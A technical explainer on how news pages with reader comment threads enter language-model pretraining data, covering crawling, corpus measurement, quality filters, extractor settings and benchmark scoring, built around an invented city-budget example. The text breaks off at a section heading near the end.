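# Pretraining on web pages that join news articles to unmoderated comment threads

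## How an article and its comments become one training document

Large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, acquire most of their knowledge of language and the world in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Much of the vast amount of text used in pretraining comes from web pages. A newspaper's web page often contains an article that reporters wrote and editors checked, followed by a thread of reader comments that, on some sites, nobody checked. Such a mixed page can enter the training data as one continuous text. People who prepare the data have to decide what to do with the comments, and people who evaluate a finished model may want to know whether the comments affected it.

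In pretraining a model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model so that this token would have been slightly more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum

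−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

Every token after the start adds one term, and the formula has no place for who wrote it.

As a running example, suppose a newspaper's website carries a 600-word report on a city budget, followed by 40 comments of 50 words each. The comments account for 2,000 of the 2,600 words, or 77%. If the report and the comments average about the same number of tokens per word, the comments also supply about 77% of the page's next-token predictions in training. Their share of what the model learns may differ, because a comment that the model already predicts well changes it very little.

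The order of the text also matters, because a typical language model predicts each token from the ones before it. When the article comes first, the model can use it to predict the comments but can't use the comments to predict the article. The thread is therefore most directly a source for learning what sort of text follows a news report.

### From web page to plain text

The largest public source of crawled pages is Common Crawl, a non-profit whose software follows links across the web and stores copies of pages. Common Crawl announced that its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. The crawler generally takes only a random subset of a website's pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* cites a Mozilla audit in which 64% of the language models released between 2019 and 2023 had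 been trained on Common Crawl data, usually through a filtered dataset that someone else had built from it.

The crawler stores HTML, the code a browser uses to display a page, and someone then has to turn it into plain text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but as Nagel (2023) points out in *Common Crawl*, that version keeps boilerplate such as navigation menus, headers and footers. Many dataset builders go back to the HTML and run an extractor, software that selects which parts of a page to keep. The loss at this step can be large. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied the extractor Trafilatura to the whole archive and obtained at least 500 characters of cleaned text from 112.7 billion of 194.9 billion page captures, or 58%.

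An extractor is designed to keep the main content of a page, but definitions differ on whether that includes comments, so the same city-budget page may yield 600 words with one setting and 2,600 with another. The longer version is a single document with 41 segments, one by the reporter and 40 by readers. A visitor to the site can see where the article stops because the thread has its own heading, typeface, user names and dates, but in plain text only a line break may separate the two.

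Separating comments from articles afterwards is laborious. Guille-Escuret, Cafiero and Ward (2020), in *No comment Addressing comment sections in web analysis*, wanted to remove comments from collections of websites that social scientists study. They found that sites code their comment sections in so many ways that a person has to identify the HTML patterns before a program can remove the comments. They also warned against removing only the threads that are easy to find. The way a site codes its comments reflects its owner's money and skill, so a partial clean-up can drop or distort particular groups of sites.

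### Which comments a crawler captures

Whether the 40 comments reach an extractor depends on how the newspaper delivers them. A browser first receives the page's HTML and then runs its JavaScript, small programs that can fetch more text and insert it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) explains that Common Crawl saves the HTML without running any scripts, so its files lack content that needs a script. According to the same paper, comments are typically in the HTML as plain text.

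The typical arrangement has many exceptions. Gabe's *User Comments And The Difference Between Indexable And Indexed*, a consultant's account of auditing websites for search engines, describes several. Some sites had their comments in the original HTML, which is the default for the publishing system WordPress. Others needed JavaScript or placed the thread in an iframe, a frame that displays a page from a different address, and some loaded nothing until the visitor clicked a button. Outside comment providers mostly use scripts. Disqus, for example, has site owners paste in code that loads the thread, and by default it shows 50 comments at first on a desktop computer and 20 on a phone. If the city newspaper used Disqus this way, Common Crawl would archive the 600-word report and an empty container where the thread should be.

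A site can get around this by copying its Disqus comments into its own database and printing them into the HTML, which Gabe recommends to owners who want search engines to find them. FastComments' script checks whether the visitor is a crawler and, if so, displays up to 2,000 comments without an iframe, according to the company's *Dropping The iframe for SEO* (2022). That helps with Google, which runs scripts, but it should do nothing for Common Crawl's crawler, which never runs the script. So a thread that appears in a Google search may still be missing from Common Crawl, and a company that runs its own crawler with a full browser may collect threads that Common Crawl lacks.

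Gabe's quickest test of whether a page's HTML includes its comments is to open the browser's "view source" window, which shows the HTML before scripts run, and search for a phrase from a visible comment. This takes about a minute. For a corpus, the equivalent is to sample news pages from the raw archive and check their HTML for comments. The mix of static and script-loaded threads depends on which outlets and years the corpus covers, so a sample from it is more informative than any figure for the whole web.

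Publishers also keep crawlers away on purpose. A site can post a robots.txt file listing addresses that crawlers should not visit, and Common Crawl obeys it. Nagel shows the file of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, whose default rules block the addresses that serve comment threads but allow articles. Other publishers block the crawler entirely. In *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, monthly volume falls noticeably from about mid-2023. The documentation does not establish the cause, but it notes that later material may underrepresent outlets that block the crawler. Search Engine Journal reports that 75% of top American and British publishers block AI training crawlers, and it found only three records from bbc.com in the July 2026 crawl. Mixed pages from large newspapers are therefore more likely to come from older crawls, and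 the arguments in their threads are likely to be old too.

A page's length matters only if it is extremely long, because Common Crawl truncates pages above a fixed size. The limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since, according to a correction notice attached to *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026). Comments usually sit at the bottom of the page, so truncation would remove them first. But Nagel puts the average page on a .com address at about 153 KiB, and 40 comments are far too few to reach either limit.

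### What the comments contain

The invented page is, if anything, modest. *Stay on Topic, Please* (Alshehri, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2021) gives the number and average length of articles and comments from five outlets, collected between October 2015 and February 2017. Multiplying each number by the average length gives a rough share of comment text for each outlet, assuming a crawler captures every comment. The last two columns of the table come from a sample of comments that the researchers labelled by hand to train a classifier. They show the share of comments with no connection to the article and the share that discuss the same matter.

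| Outlet | Comments per article | Words per article | Words per comment | Comment share of words | Irrelevant | Directly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | about 240 | 250 | 22 | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| The Guardian | about 270 | 797 | 54 | 95% | 24% | 5% |
| MarketWatch | about 40 | 512 | 42 | 76% | 22% | 7% |
| Wall Street Journal | about 90 | 164 | 57 | 97% | 33% | 8% |
| Daily Mail | about 100 | 487 | 28 | 85% | 48% | 15% |

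MarketWatch comes very close to the city-budget page. The Journal averages just 164 words per article, so the collection may hold only the openings of paywalled articles, which would inflate its comment share. These are also complete threads, gathered for research on comments, while an ordinary crawl would often capture only the first screenful or nothing. These figures don't measure how much comment text whole training corpora contain.

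To obtain the relevance figures, Alshehri and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 article-comment pairs from each outlet, and three native English speakers independently labelled every pair. They labelled a comment "relevant" if it discussed the same matter as the article, and "same entities" if it did not discuss that matter but mentioned the same main people or organisations within the same field. A comment that shared only the article's field, such as politics, was "same category", and any other comment was "irrelevant". The researchers scored these labels from 3 down to 0, averaged the three scores for each pair and rounded to the nearest whole number.

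Averaging makes both ends of the scale hard to reach. A comment ends up as relevant only if at least two of the three annotators chose that label and the third was no more than one label away, and the same holds for irrelevant. Other disagreements end up in the middle, and the annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.42 for the Wall Street Journal to 0.66 for Fox News. The irrelevant share may also be too high because the annotators saw each comment without the comments around it. Under the budget report, a reply such as "he voted against it last time" might refer to a councillor named in the previous comment, but look irrelevant on its own. A language model that reads the whole thread in order has that context.

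Even with a generous allowance for error, few comments engage directly with the article. If the ranges hold for the 40 comments on the city budget, between 1 and 6 would be about the same matter as the article, and between 9 and 19 would have no connection to it. The rest would be about the mayor in some other context, or about politics generally.

Comments that engage with an article tend to address only part of it. In *Public Sphere 2.0*, Mullick, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) had two annotators score comments against individual paragraphs for 50 articles from the Guardian and 50 from the New York Times. About 49% of the comments at each paper centred on two or three particular paragraphs, more often early ones. A further 43% or so were classed as relating to the whole article, but that figure is of little use because it also included comments that were irrelevant to every paragraph. In a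 training document, a reader's objection to the second paragraph of the budget report may appear 2,000 words below it, after dozens of comments on other things, with no quotation to show what it answers.

A comment on a budget article can stay on topic and still insult the council. Moderation affects civility far more than relevance, and its effect on training data depends on timing. If the newspaper reviews comments before they appear, a rejected comment never enters the HTML. If it removes them afterwards, a crawler may already have copied them, and Common Crawl describes its raw archive files as immutable once written. An insult that was online for a single day can therefore remain available to dataset builders for years, so the newspaper's current policy is a poor guide to what an old crawl contains. Moderation for abuse also lets through polite comments that are false, because it does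 not check facts.

### Three hypotheses about the trained model

These measurements describe the training text, and none involves a trained language model. No known published experiment compares the same model trained with and without the comments under news articles, so the possible effects are hypotheses, and evidence for or against them has to come from related settings.

Suppose the budget report includes a 4% rise in property tax. One reader claims without evidence that the mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract. Another blames the deficit on immigrants.

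The contract claim appears in the same document as the newspaper's name, the mayor's name and a good deal of accurate reporting, and perhaps only a line break marks the change of author. A model trained on many such pages might later present the claim as the newspaper's own reporting. Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe a similar hazard for human researchers, who can credit a website with views and links that its commenters posted and its owner rejects.

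Even without labels, however, training rewards a model for distinguishing an article's author from its commenters, because they write differently. Alshehri and colleagues describe comments as terse and colloquial, with misspellings and faulty grammar, and a model that detects the change in style will predict the following tokens better. How far this protects the model from confusing the two is an open question, and the protection is probably weakest for fluent, confident comments that read like another paragraph of the article.

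A model could learn associations about groups from remarks like the one about immigrants, even if it never mistakes who wrote them. If hostile remarks about a group regularly follow reports on budgets, crime or housing, a model that predicts well will give such remarks a higher probability after reports of that kind. A test would have to establish whether the association stays confined to imitations of comment threads or spreads to the model's ordinary answers.

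Misplaced authority concerns trust in sources, not any single claim. Calibration of authority is how closely a model's trust in a source matches that source's reliability. Mixed pages could upset it in two opposite ways. The model might trust readers' assertions too much because they appear under a respected newspaper's name, or trust the newspaper too little because its name so often precedes rumour and abuse. Since these errors could partly cancel in an average, a test has to measure trust in publishers and trust in users separately.

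## Measuring how much comment text a corpus contains

If comments affect a model in any of these ways, the size of the effect should depend partly on how much comment text the model read. One way to estimate that amount is to have a classifier label every document, for example as news or discussion, and add up the tokens under each label. This works on billions of pages, but it gives each page a single label, so it doesn't separate an article from the comments below it. A person can measure the comments directly by marking where the article ends and the comments begin, but only on a random sample of a few hundred pages. The large published figures come from classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about comments under news articles.

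### One label for each page

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages by topic and by format. It has 24 formats, which describe a page's style, purpose and origin. The News Article format covers journalists' reports on current events. The Comment Section format covers pages with multiple posts or comments, and its definition gives Reddit and the threads under news articles as examples.

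The labels originate with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta. The researchers gave it each page's URL and plain text, along with descriptions of the 24 formats, and asked for the best match. Running such a large model over a whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to reproduce its labels, first on a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 labelled by the large one.

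Wettig and colleagues ran the classifier on 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, after removing duplicates and obviously noisy pages. The Comment Section category made up 8.3% of the corpus (about 16.6 billion tokens), and News Article made up 9.0% (about 18 billion).

The 8.3% includes discussion forums as well as reader comments, so much of it may have nothing to do with news. The two share a label because the language models' choices between them were uncertain. A page of motorcycle repair advice on a hobby forum therefore counts the same as a thread under a newspaper report.

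Mixed pages cause a different problem, because the model had to give each page a single format, whichever was most prominent. On the city-budget page, the comments are more prominent by length, but the address and opening paragraphs belong to a newspaper. Labelling the page News Article counts 2,000 words of comments as news, while labelling it Comment Section counts 600 words of reporting as comments. The total for news comments could therefore be well below 8.3% or above it. Adding the two labels together doesn't give an upper limit, because editorials also attract comments but belong to a different format, Nonfiction Writing.

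The classifier's accuracy is little help in measuring how much comment text a corpus contains. Its format label matched the large model's 91.8% of the time, but this figure covers only the 79% of test pages where the large model put at least 75% probability on a single format. Mixed pages may be common among the other 21%.

Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) gives each of its 23.6 billion documents a primary label and can add a secondary one when a document fits two categories. One of its labelling schemes reuses WebOrganizer's formats, so a short database query can find every page labelled as both News Article and Comment Section. This would help find mixed pages, but it would measure the amount of comment text poorly, because a page with three comments could receive the same two labels as a page with three hundred.

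### How quality filters change the share

Most developers filter a corpus like this further before training on it. A quality filter scores whole documents and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which also changes the mix of formats. Wettig and colleagues applied two well-known filters to their corpus, each time keeping the top-scoring documents up to a total of about 30 billion tokens. The table shows the share of tokens in six of the formats.

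| Format | Before filtering | After DCLM-fasttext | After FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| News Article | 9.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |

Before filtering, the corpus had slightly more text from news than from comment sections. The DCLM-fasttext and FineWeb-Edu filters each discard about 85% of the tokens. DCLM-fasttext kept roughly 22% of the comment section text and only 6.5% of the news, which left three times as much text from comment sections as from news. FineWeb-Edu kept about 8% of the comment section text and 11% of the news. Two developers who start from the same crawl can therefore end up with very different amounts of discussion, even if neither made a decision about comments.

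The examples used to train the filters may explain why. DCLM-fasttext, from the training-set benchmark *DataComp-LM* (2024), is a simple classifier that classifies documents by their words and pairs of adjacent words. Its developers trained it to distinguish 200,000 positive examples from 200,000 random web pages. Half of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each of these forum examples joined a question to its highest-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least 5. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the positive set as mostly instruction-formatted and question-answer text.

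A filter trained on Reddit answers probably favours pages that read like Reddit answers. The table is consistent with this, as Q&A forums more than tripled their share while product pages lost three quarters of theirs. News reports may do badly because they are common among the random pages and rare among the positives. The growth in creative writing is harder to attribute to Reddit, but the synthetic half of the examples might explain it.

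Even if the inference is right, it may not apply to comments under news articles. The filter's positive examples are popular answers that explain something, whereas the news comments in Alshehri and colleagues' samples were terse and often off topic. DCLM-fasttext could therefore raise the Comment Section share by keeping helpful forum posts while discarding most newspaper threads. Wettig and colleagues also found that the filter's effect depends heavily on which documents it picks within each category. When they copied its mix of topics and formats but chose documents at random within each category, the trained model achieved 35% of the filter's average improvement on benchmarks.

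A direct test would be to train the filter with and without the Reddit examples, then compare the formats each version keeps. *DataComp-LM* includes filters trained on other positive examples, such as Wikipedia, but compares them by the benchmark scores of models trained on the filtered data. The test would also need separate labels for newspaper threads and forums to isolate the effect on news comments.

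FineWeb-Edu's preference is easier to explain because its developers chose it deliberately. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, with an emphasis on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, and then trained a classifier to predict those scores. Comment threads seldom resemble lessons, so one would expect them to make up a lower share of FineWeb-Edu.

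It is still unclear whether the filter responds to what a comment teaches or to how it is written. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) investigates this kind of problem by automatically reformatting existing web text. The same method would work on comments. One could rewrite a sound explanation from a thread in the style of an encyclopedia and check whether its score rises.

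### Classifiers that allow several labels

In linguistics, a register is a kind of text defined by the situation in which it is used, and a page with more than one register is a hybrid. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, trained a classifier that can give a document several of 25 registers at once. Interactive Discussion is one of the main registers, and News Report is a subtype of another, Narrative. A page like the city-budget one could in principle receive both labels.

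HPLT v2, a collection of about 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages, includes this classifier's labels and confidence scores for each document. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6.5% of the English data is Interactive Discussion, 18.1% is Narrative and 23.6% has multiple labels. The categories add up to about 100%, so a page with both a news report and a discussion would be in the 23.6%. That group also contains every other combination, such as recipes with personal stories. The published table does not separate these combinations, but anyone can use the document labels to count the pages labeled as both Narrative and Interactive Discussion.

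The count would still miss most comments, because Burchell and colleagues set their extractor, Trafilatura, to leave comments out, and the classifier labelled only the text that remained. A page with both labels might be one where Trafilatura failed to detect the comment thread, so the pair of labels is more useful for finding extraction errors than for estimating how common comments are on the web. That estimate would require extracting the pages again with comments included and rerunning the classifier.

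Even then, a long article could keep the comments out of the classifier's input. The underlying language model, XLM-R Large, accepts at most 512 tokens, and Henriksson and colleagues used the first 512 tokens of each document in most of their experiments. The city-budget report has 600 words and therefore at least 600 tokens, so a classifier limited to the first 512 would not reach the first comment. WebOrganizer's classifier accepts 8,192 tokens, which is enough for this page but not for a typical Guardian thread of about 270 comments.

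Two labels also don't show where each register occurs on the page. Henriksson and colleagues describe some hybrids with registers in separate parts of the page, and others that mix purposes throughout. A news report followed by a comment thread is the first kind, but a forum post that recounts a news event could receive the same labels. The researchers found that the main difficulty was telling hybrids from non-hybrids. The newer *HPLT 3.0* (2025) also has register labels, though not for every language.

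### Auditing a sample by hand

None of these labels shows where an article stops, so people have to mark segments to measure comment text. Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how hard this is in *Babbar26 main × genre*. They marked the main content of 1,111 web pages in five languages, under rules that excluded comments on article pages. They then compared two sets of annotations piece by piece, counting each stretch of text, image or form element once.

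On article pages the annotations agreed on 82.3% of the pieces. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.642, the lowest value for any type of page. Bournonville and colleagues attribute this to the subtle boundary between the article, the comments and related material. Their scheme has only two categories, main content and noise, so a reader's comment gets the same label as a cookie notice. An audit of comments needs at least three categories, one each for the article, comments and everything else.

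Written rules for difficult cases seem to help annotators agree. Bournonville and colleagues had annotators classify whole pages by type, and the annotators initially agreed on 84.5% of them. After the researchers added rules for ambiguous pages and repeated the exercise, agreement rose to 97.1%. An audit of mixed pages would need rules for cases such as a reporter replying in the thread, an editor's selection of readers' letters, or a social media post quoted in the article.

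Suppose auditors draw 400 news pages at random from a corpus and find comments on 60 of them. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same for real ones. The estimated share of pages with comments is 60/400, or 15%. An approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the estimated share and n is the number of pages. With p = 0.15 and n = 400, the second term is about 0.035, so the interval runs from 11.5% to 18.5%. Halving its width would take about 1,600 pages.

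The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the pages are independent. News pages often aren't, because a publisher tends to use the same comment system across its site. Suppose the 400 pages consist of 10 from each of 40 outlets, and that pages from the same outlet have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they carry comments. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the interval widens to between about 7% and 23%. Sampling more outlets, with fewer pages from each, would narrow it.

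The choice of pages to sample from can distort the estimate more than either source of error. Sampling only the pages that WebOrganizer labels News Article would leave out the mixed pages labeled Comment Section, which are likely to have the longest threads. Auditors can more safely start with a list of news publishers' web addresses, then discard front pages, topic listings and anything else that isn't an article.

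### From pages to tokens

A finding that 15% of news pages have comments does not mean that 15% of the text on news pages is comments. The share of tokens also depends on the length of the threads. If p is the share of pages with comments, c is the average length of the comment text on those pages, and a is the average length of an article across all the pages, then comments make up

pc / (a + pc)

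of the article and comment text combined. With 600-word articles and 2,000 words of comments, as on the city-budget page, this is 300/900, or 33%. If the crawler captured only the first 10 comments of 50 words each, it falls to 11%. With threads of 270 comments averaging 54 words, as at the Guardian, it rises to 78%. The share of pages is 15% in all three cases.

A few long threads can raise the token share substantially. If one of the 60 threads had 1,000 comments and the rest had 40, that single page would raise the share from 33% to 41%. The interval for the share of pages doesn't account for this, so the token share needs its own. An auditor can estimate one with the bootstrap, which means drawing outlets at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as before, recalculating the share, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives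 an approximate interval. To describe what a model was trained on, the audit has to sample the corpus after all filtering, and it should count each document as many times as it was used in training.

Auditors should mark the segments with the archived HTML beside the extracted text, because the HTML usually shows where the thread begins and contains comments that the extractor removed.

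## Extracting the text with rule-based tools

A comment in an archived page reaches the training corpus only if the extractor keeps it. The largest public datasets use rule-based extractors, which apply fixed tests to each part of a page. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that such rules scale well and that neural extractors have had very little testing on large pretraining corpora. None of the rules can identify who wrote a passage. The extractors keep or discard a comment based on its length, its wording and the names that the site's developers gave to parts of the page.

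### How each tool selects text

jusText splits a page into blocks, roughly one per paragraph, and classifies each block as main content or boilerplate. It uses the block's length, its link density and its share of stopwords. Link density is the proportion of the text that sits inside links, which is close to 1 for a menu and close to 0 for an ordinary paragraph. Stopwords are very common words such as "the", "of" and "it". Sentences need them, while menus and lists of tags mostly do without. A short block gives these tests little to work with, so jusText also considers its neighbours, and a one-line paragraph in the middle of an article usually survives.

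According to *Trafilatura* (Barbaresi, 2021), Boilerpipe relies on features similar to jusText's, mainly word counts and link density. Boilerpipe gets its thresholds from a classifier trained on labelled pages, whereas jusText uses thresholds set by hand.

Readability scores containers, HTML elements that hold other elements, such as the one around an article's paragraphs. *Multilingual Evaluation of Main Content Extractors for Web Pages* (Bournonville, Dias and colleagues, 2025) lists the features it uses as character count, comma count and link density. *Finding the main content*, the manual of turbohtml, which has the same design, explains part of the scoring. Each paragraph of at least 25 characters adds one point to its container, plus one point per comma, because commas roughly indicate the number of clauses. Readability also checks the class and id, which are labels that developers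 attach to elements. A label such as "article" or "entry" raises a container's score, and "comment" or "sidebar" lowers it.

Trafilatura starts from these labels. Barbaresi writes that it first deletes elements with names like "nav", then looks for one that typically holds an article, such as a section with the id "entry-content". According to its source code, Trafilatura then makes two passes over that element to delete link-heavy divisions, lists and paragraphs. If too little text remains, the program gathers stray paragraphs, quotations and tables from the whole page. It can also run Readability and jusText as backups and use their output.

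Resiliparse has the simplest rules. With the setting `main_content=True`, it removes navigation, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and any elements it recognises as invisible, according to its *HTML2Text* manual. Its developers, the research group Webis (2023), described it as the fastest extractor in their own benchmark by an order of magnitude, though not yet the best. The Marin project's notes on extraction methods, *246*, report that Resiliparse leaves noise inside elements meant for content but discards text inside an `<aside>`, the HTML element for side material. Resiliparse could therefore remove comments from one newspaper's pages but keep similar comments on another's because the two sites use different tags.

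### Why a long comment can pass as article text

Suppose one of the 40 comments on the city budget reads:

> The council says it has no money for the roads, but it found the money for a car park that nobody asked for. I have lived on this street for thirty years and have never seen it in a worse state.

This comment has 50 words, about 230 characters, two commas and no links. Around 30 of the words are stopwords, a density of about 0.6. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*, the reference page for a data-preparation tool, lists a default minimum stopword density of 0.32. By every measure that jusText uses, the comment resembles a paragraph from the budget report.

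The scoring that turbohtml describes gives the comment three points, one for its length and two for its commas. If the 600-word report consists of 12 paragraphs that score the same, it earns 36 points. Forty such comments in one container earn 120, so on these points alone the thread would outscore the article. The extractor has to rely on the container's label to prevent this. Readability's rule against comments matches a container with the id "comments", but it would not match one that the newspaper had called "reader-voices".

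Short comments are easier to exclude. A one-word reply such as "Typical" fails any length test, although jusText may keep it if it stands between two long comments. A tool that filters by length and stopwords therefore tends to keep the longer and more fluent comments. These are also the easiest to mistake for reporting, so a small remainder of comment text may pose a larger risk of misattribution than its word count suggests.

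### The city-budget page in two configurations

Suppose the page's HTML ends as follows, with the thread inside the article element.

```
<article>
  ...
  <p>The council will vote on library opening hours in March.</p>
  <section id="comments">
    <p>The mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract.</p>
    <p>The council says it has no money for the roads, but ...</p>
    ...
  </section>
</article>
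```

The outputs below come from following Trafilatura's current source code by hand, not from running it, and they assume that the program recognises the section as a comment thread. With the default settings, Trafilatura cuts the thread out of the page, extracts the article from what is left, and then appends the comments:

```
The council will vote on library opening hours in March.
The mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract.
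The council says it has no money for the roads, but ...
```

The document has about 2,600 words. Trafilatura detected where the comment thread begins, but its plain-text output marks that point only with a line break, so the unsupported claim about the contract reads like the next sentence of the news report.

With `include_comments=False` and `favor_precision=True`, Trafilatura deletes the thread before it looks for the article, and the document ends after about 600 words:

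```
The council will vote on library opening hours in March.
```

The second setting matters because, when a developer sets only `include_comments=False`, the code skips the step that finds the thread and cuts it out. The thread is then still in the page when Trafilatura looks for the article. On this page it is inside the article element, so the comments can come out as part of the article unless a general clean-up rule catches them. Switching comments off could then produce the same 2,600 words as leaving them on, and the mistake would be harder to detect because Trafilatura now treats the comments as main text.

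Comments can also return to the article text if one of Trafilatura's backup extractors keeps the thread, because the backups work on copies of the page made before Trafilatura removed it. Under the default settings, the comments can then appear twice. Barbaresi explains that when the outputs differ, a much longer one is usually preferred, so 2,600 words would usually be chosen over 600. Trafilatura's *Python usage* states that precision mode skips the fallback stages, but in the main function's code only the last of those stages depends on that mode. Adding `fast=True` skips the comparison with Readability and jusText.

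Some pages have two comment areas, such as an editor's selection above the full thread. The code stops searching after it has extracted one, so the other can remain in the article.

A developer who wants to keep the comments can avoid the ambiguous line break by using Trafilatura's `bare_extraction` function, which returns the article and the comments as separate fields. Anyone who plans to label or down-weight the comments later needs that separation, because a plain-text corpus doesn't preserve it.

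### Comment switches and their defaults

Trafilatura extracts comments by default, although Bournonville and colleagues write that extractors are "generally configured not to extract comments". The function descriptions on Trafilatura's *Core functions* pages for versions 0.9.3 and 1.6.4 give `include_comments=True`, as does the current source code.

The confusion about whether Trafilatura extracts comments by default may come from an older edition of its tutorial *With Python*, from around version 1.9, which states that "Only `include_tables` is activated by default". That sentence follows a list of options that covers formatting, links, images and tables but not comments, so it may never have applied to comments. The same tutorial tells users to set `include_comments=False` for output without comments, which would be pointless if they were already off. In a copy of the source file *core.py*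 from about the same period, comments are on by default. The tutorial's edition for the stable release lists both comments and tables as active by default.

Resiliparse's `comments` option makes it treat comment sections as main content. The function reference for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists the default as `None`, which Python would normally treat as off. But the same line lists alternative image texts as off and link addresses as on, while the manual describes and shows the opposite for both. The printed defaults are unreliable, so developers should set `comments` explicitly.

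Some developers can't easily set Resiliparse's comments option because they call Resiliparse through another program. The extraction tool that NVIDIA documents turns on main-content extraction by default and has an option for alternative image texts, but none for comments. Its users presumably get the default in their copy of Resiliparse. Testing it on one saved news page with a known thread would show whether that default keeps comments.

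### Settings behind the large public datasets

C4, one of the earlier large web datasets, had no setting for including or excluding comments. Li and colleagues report that its developers, like those of RedPajama and Dolma, used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. Common Crawl's conversion from HTML doesn't separate comments from other text, so any thread in the original page would have entered C4's pipeline along with the menus and footers. Later filters may have removed some of this text.

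RefinedWeb and FineWeb use Trafilatura. DCLM, the dataset from *DataComp-LM*, uses Resiliparse with `main_content=True`, and its developers chose Resiliparse for its speed. Nemotron-CC uses jusText because it yielded more tokens than Trafilatura after an educational-quality filter. Li and colleagues name these tools but don't give the comment settings for RefinedWeb, FineWeb or DCLM.

The tools' defaults don't establish whether a dataset includes comments. HPLT v2 also uses Trafilatura, but Burchell and colleagues turned comments off, so two datasets with the same extractor can treat threads in opposite ways. The reliable evidence is the line of code that called the extractor, together with the installed version. Anyone with only the finished dataset can look up some of its news pages in Common Crawl's archive, choose ones with a comment thread in the HTML, and check whether phrases from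 the comments appear in the dataset.

Even when developers document whether their pipeline was set to include comments, the extracted text may not match that setting. The pipeline can fail to recognise a comment thread, for example because the thread has an unusual label, and may then keep it when set to exclude comments or miss it when set to include them.

### What benchmarks count as correct

Extractor benchmarks compare a tool's output with a reference text that people have marked on each page. A high score is evidence of good comment handling only if the reference includes or excludes comments as the user wants. Barbaresi treats comments as an optional part of the main content, whereas the 2023 Webis benchmark excludes them. Bournonville and colleagues re-examined the datasets in that benchmark and found that some reference texts contained comments on blog posts and news articles anyway.

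Comments made up 48% of the characters in the reference text of one dataset, Dragnet. Its labels distinguished comments from other content, so the researchers could delete the comments and score the extractors again. Two other datasets, CETD and CleanEval, had a similar problem but no such labels, and the researchers left them out.

The scores use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, not necessarily without gaps. If L is the length of that sequence, E the length of the extracted text and G the length of the reference, then

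precision = L / E, recall = L / G, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision falls when a tool extracts text that isn't in the reference, and recall falls when it misses text that is. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The table gives Dragnet's scores, averaged over pages, with and without comments in the reference. Because of the averaging, the F1 values can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall beside them.

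| Tool | Precision, with → without | Recall, with → without | F1, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.929 → 0.916 | 0.771 → 0.899 | 0.806 → 0.896 |
| Trafilatura | 0.916 → 0.858 | 0.834 → 0.925 | 0.839 → 0.861 |
| Boilerpipe | 0.888 → 0.852 | 0.750 → 0.858 | 0.773 → 0.838 |
| html_text | 0.474 → 0.368 | 0.995 → 0.997 | 0.604 → 0.501 |

The extractors produced the same output both times, and only the reference changed. The city-budget page shows why precision and recall moved in opposite directions. Suppose a tool returns the 600-word report and two of the comments, 700 words in all. If the reference includes the whole thread and runs to 2,600 words, everything the tool returned is correct, so precision is 1. Recall is only 700/2,600, or 0.27, and F1 is 0.42. Removing the comments from the reference raises recall to 1, because the tool returned all 600 words that remain. The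 two comments it returned now count as errors, so precision drops to 600/700, or 0.86, and F1 rises to 0.92.

The program html_text extracts all the text on a page, including boilerplate, and serves as a baseline. Its F1 fell by about 0.10 because it keeps every comment, and the cleaned reference counts them as mistakes. The original Dragnet gave higher scores to tools that kept comments, so it would have misled a developer looking for an extractor that drops them.

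Trafilatura's precision fell by 0.058, compared with 0.013 for Readability. Trafilatura may have returned more of the comments, but the paper doesn't state which comment setting the researchers used, so it's unclear whether the default caused the difference. The difference changes which tool leads, from Trafilatura on the original dataset to Readability on the cleaned one.

The same paper warns against applying results for English to other languages. On a collection of news pages, Trafilatura's average precision was 0.899 in English and 0.501 in Chinese. Bournonville and colleagues note that cues such as character and comma counts differ greatly between the two languages. How often comments remain in the extracted text may differ just as much, so an audit should sample each language separately.

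### Combining several extractors

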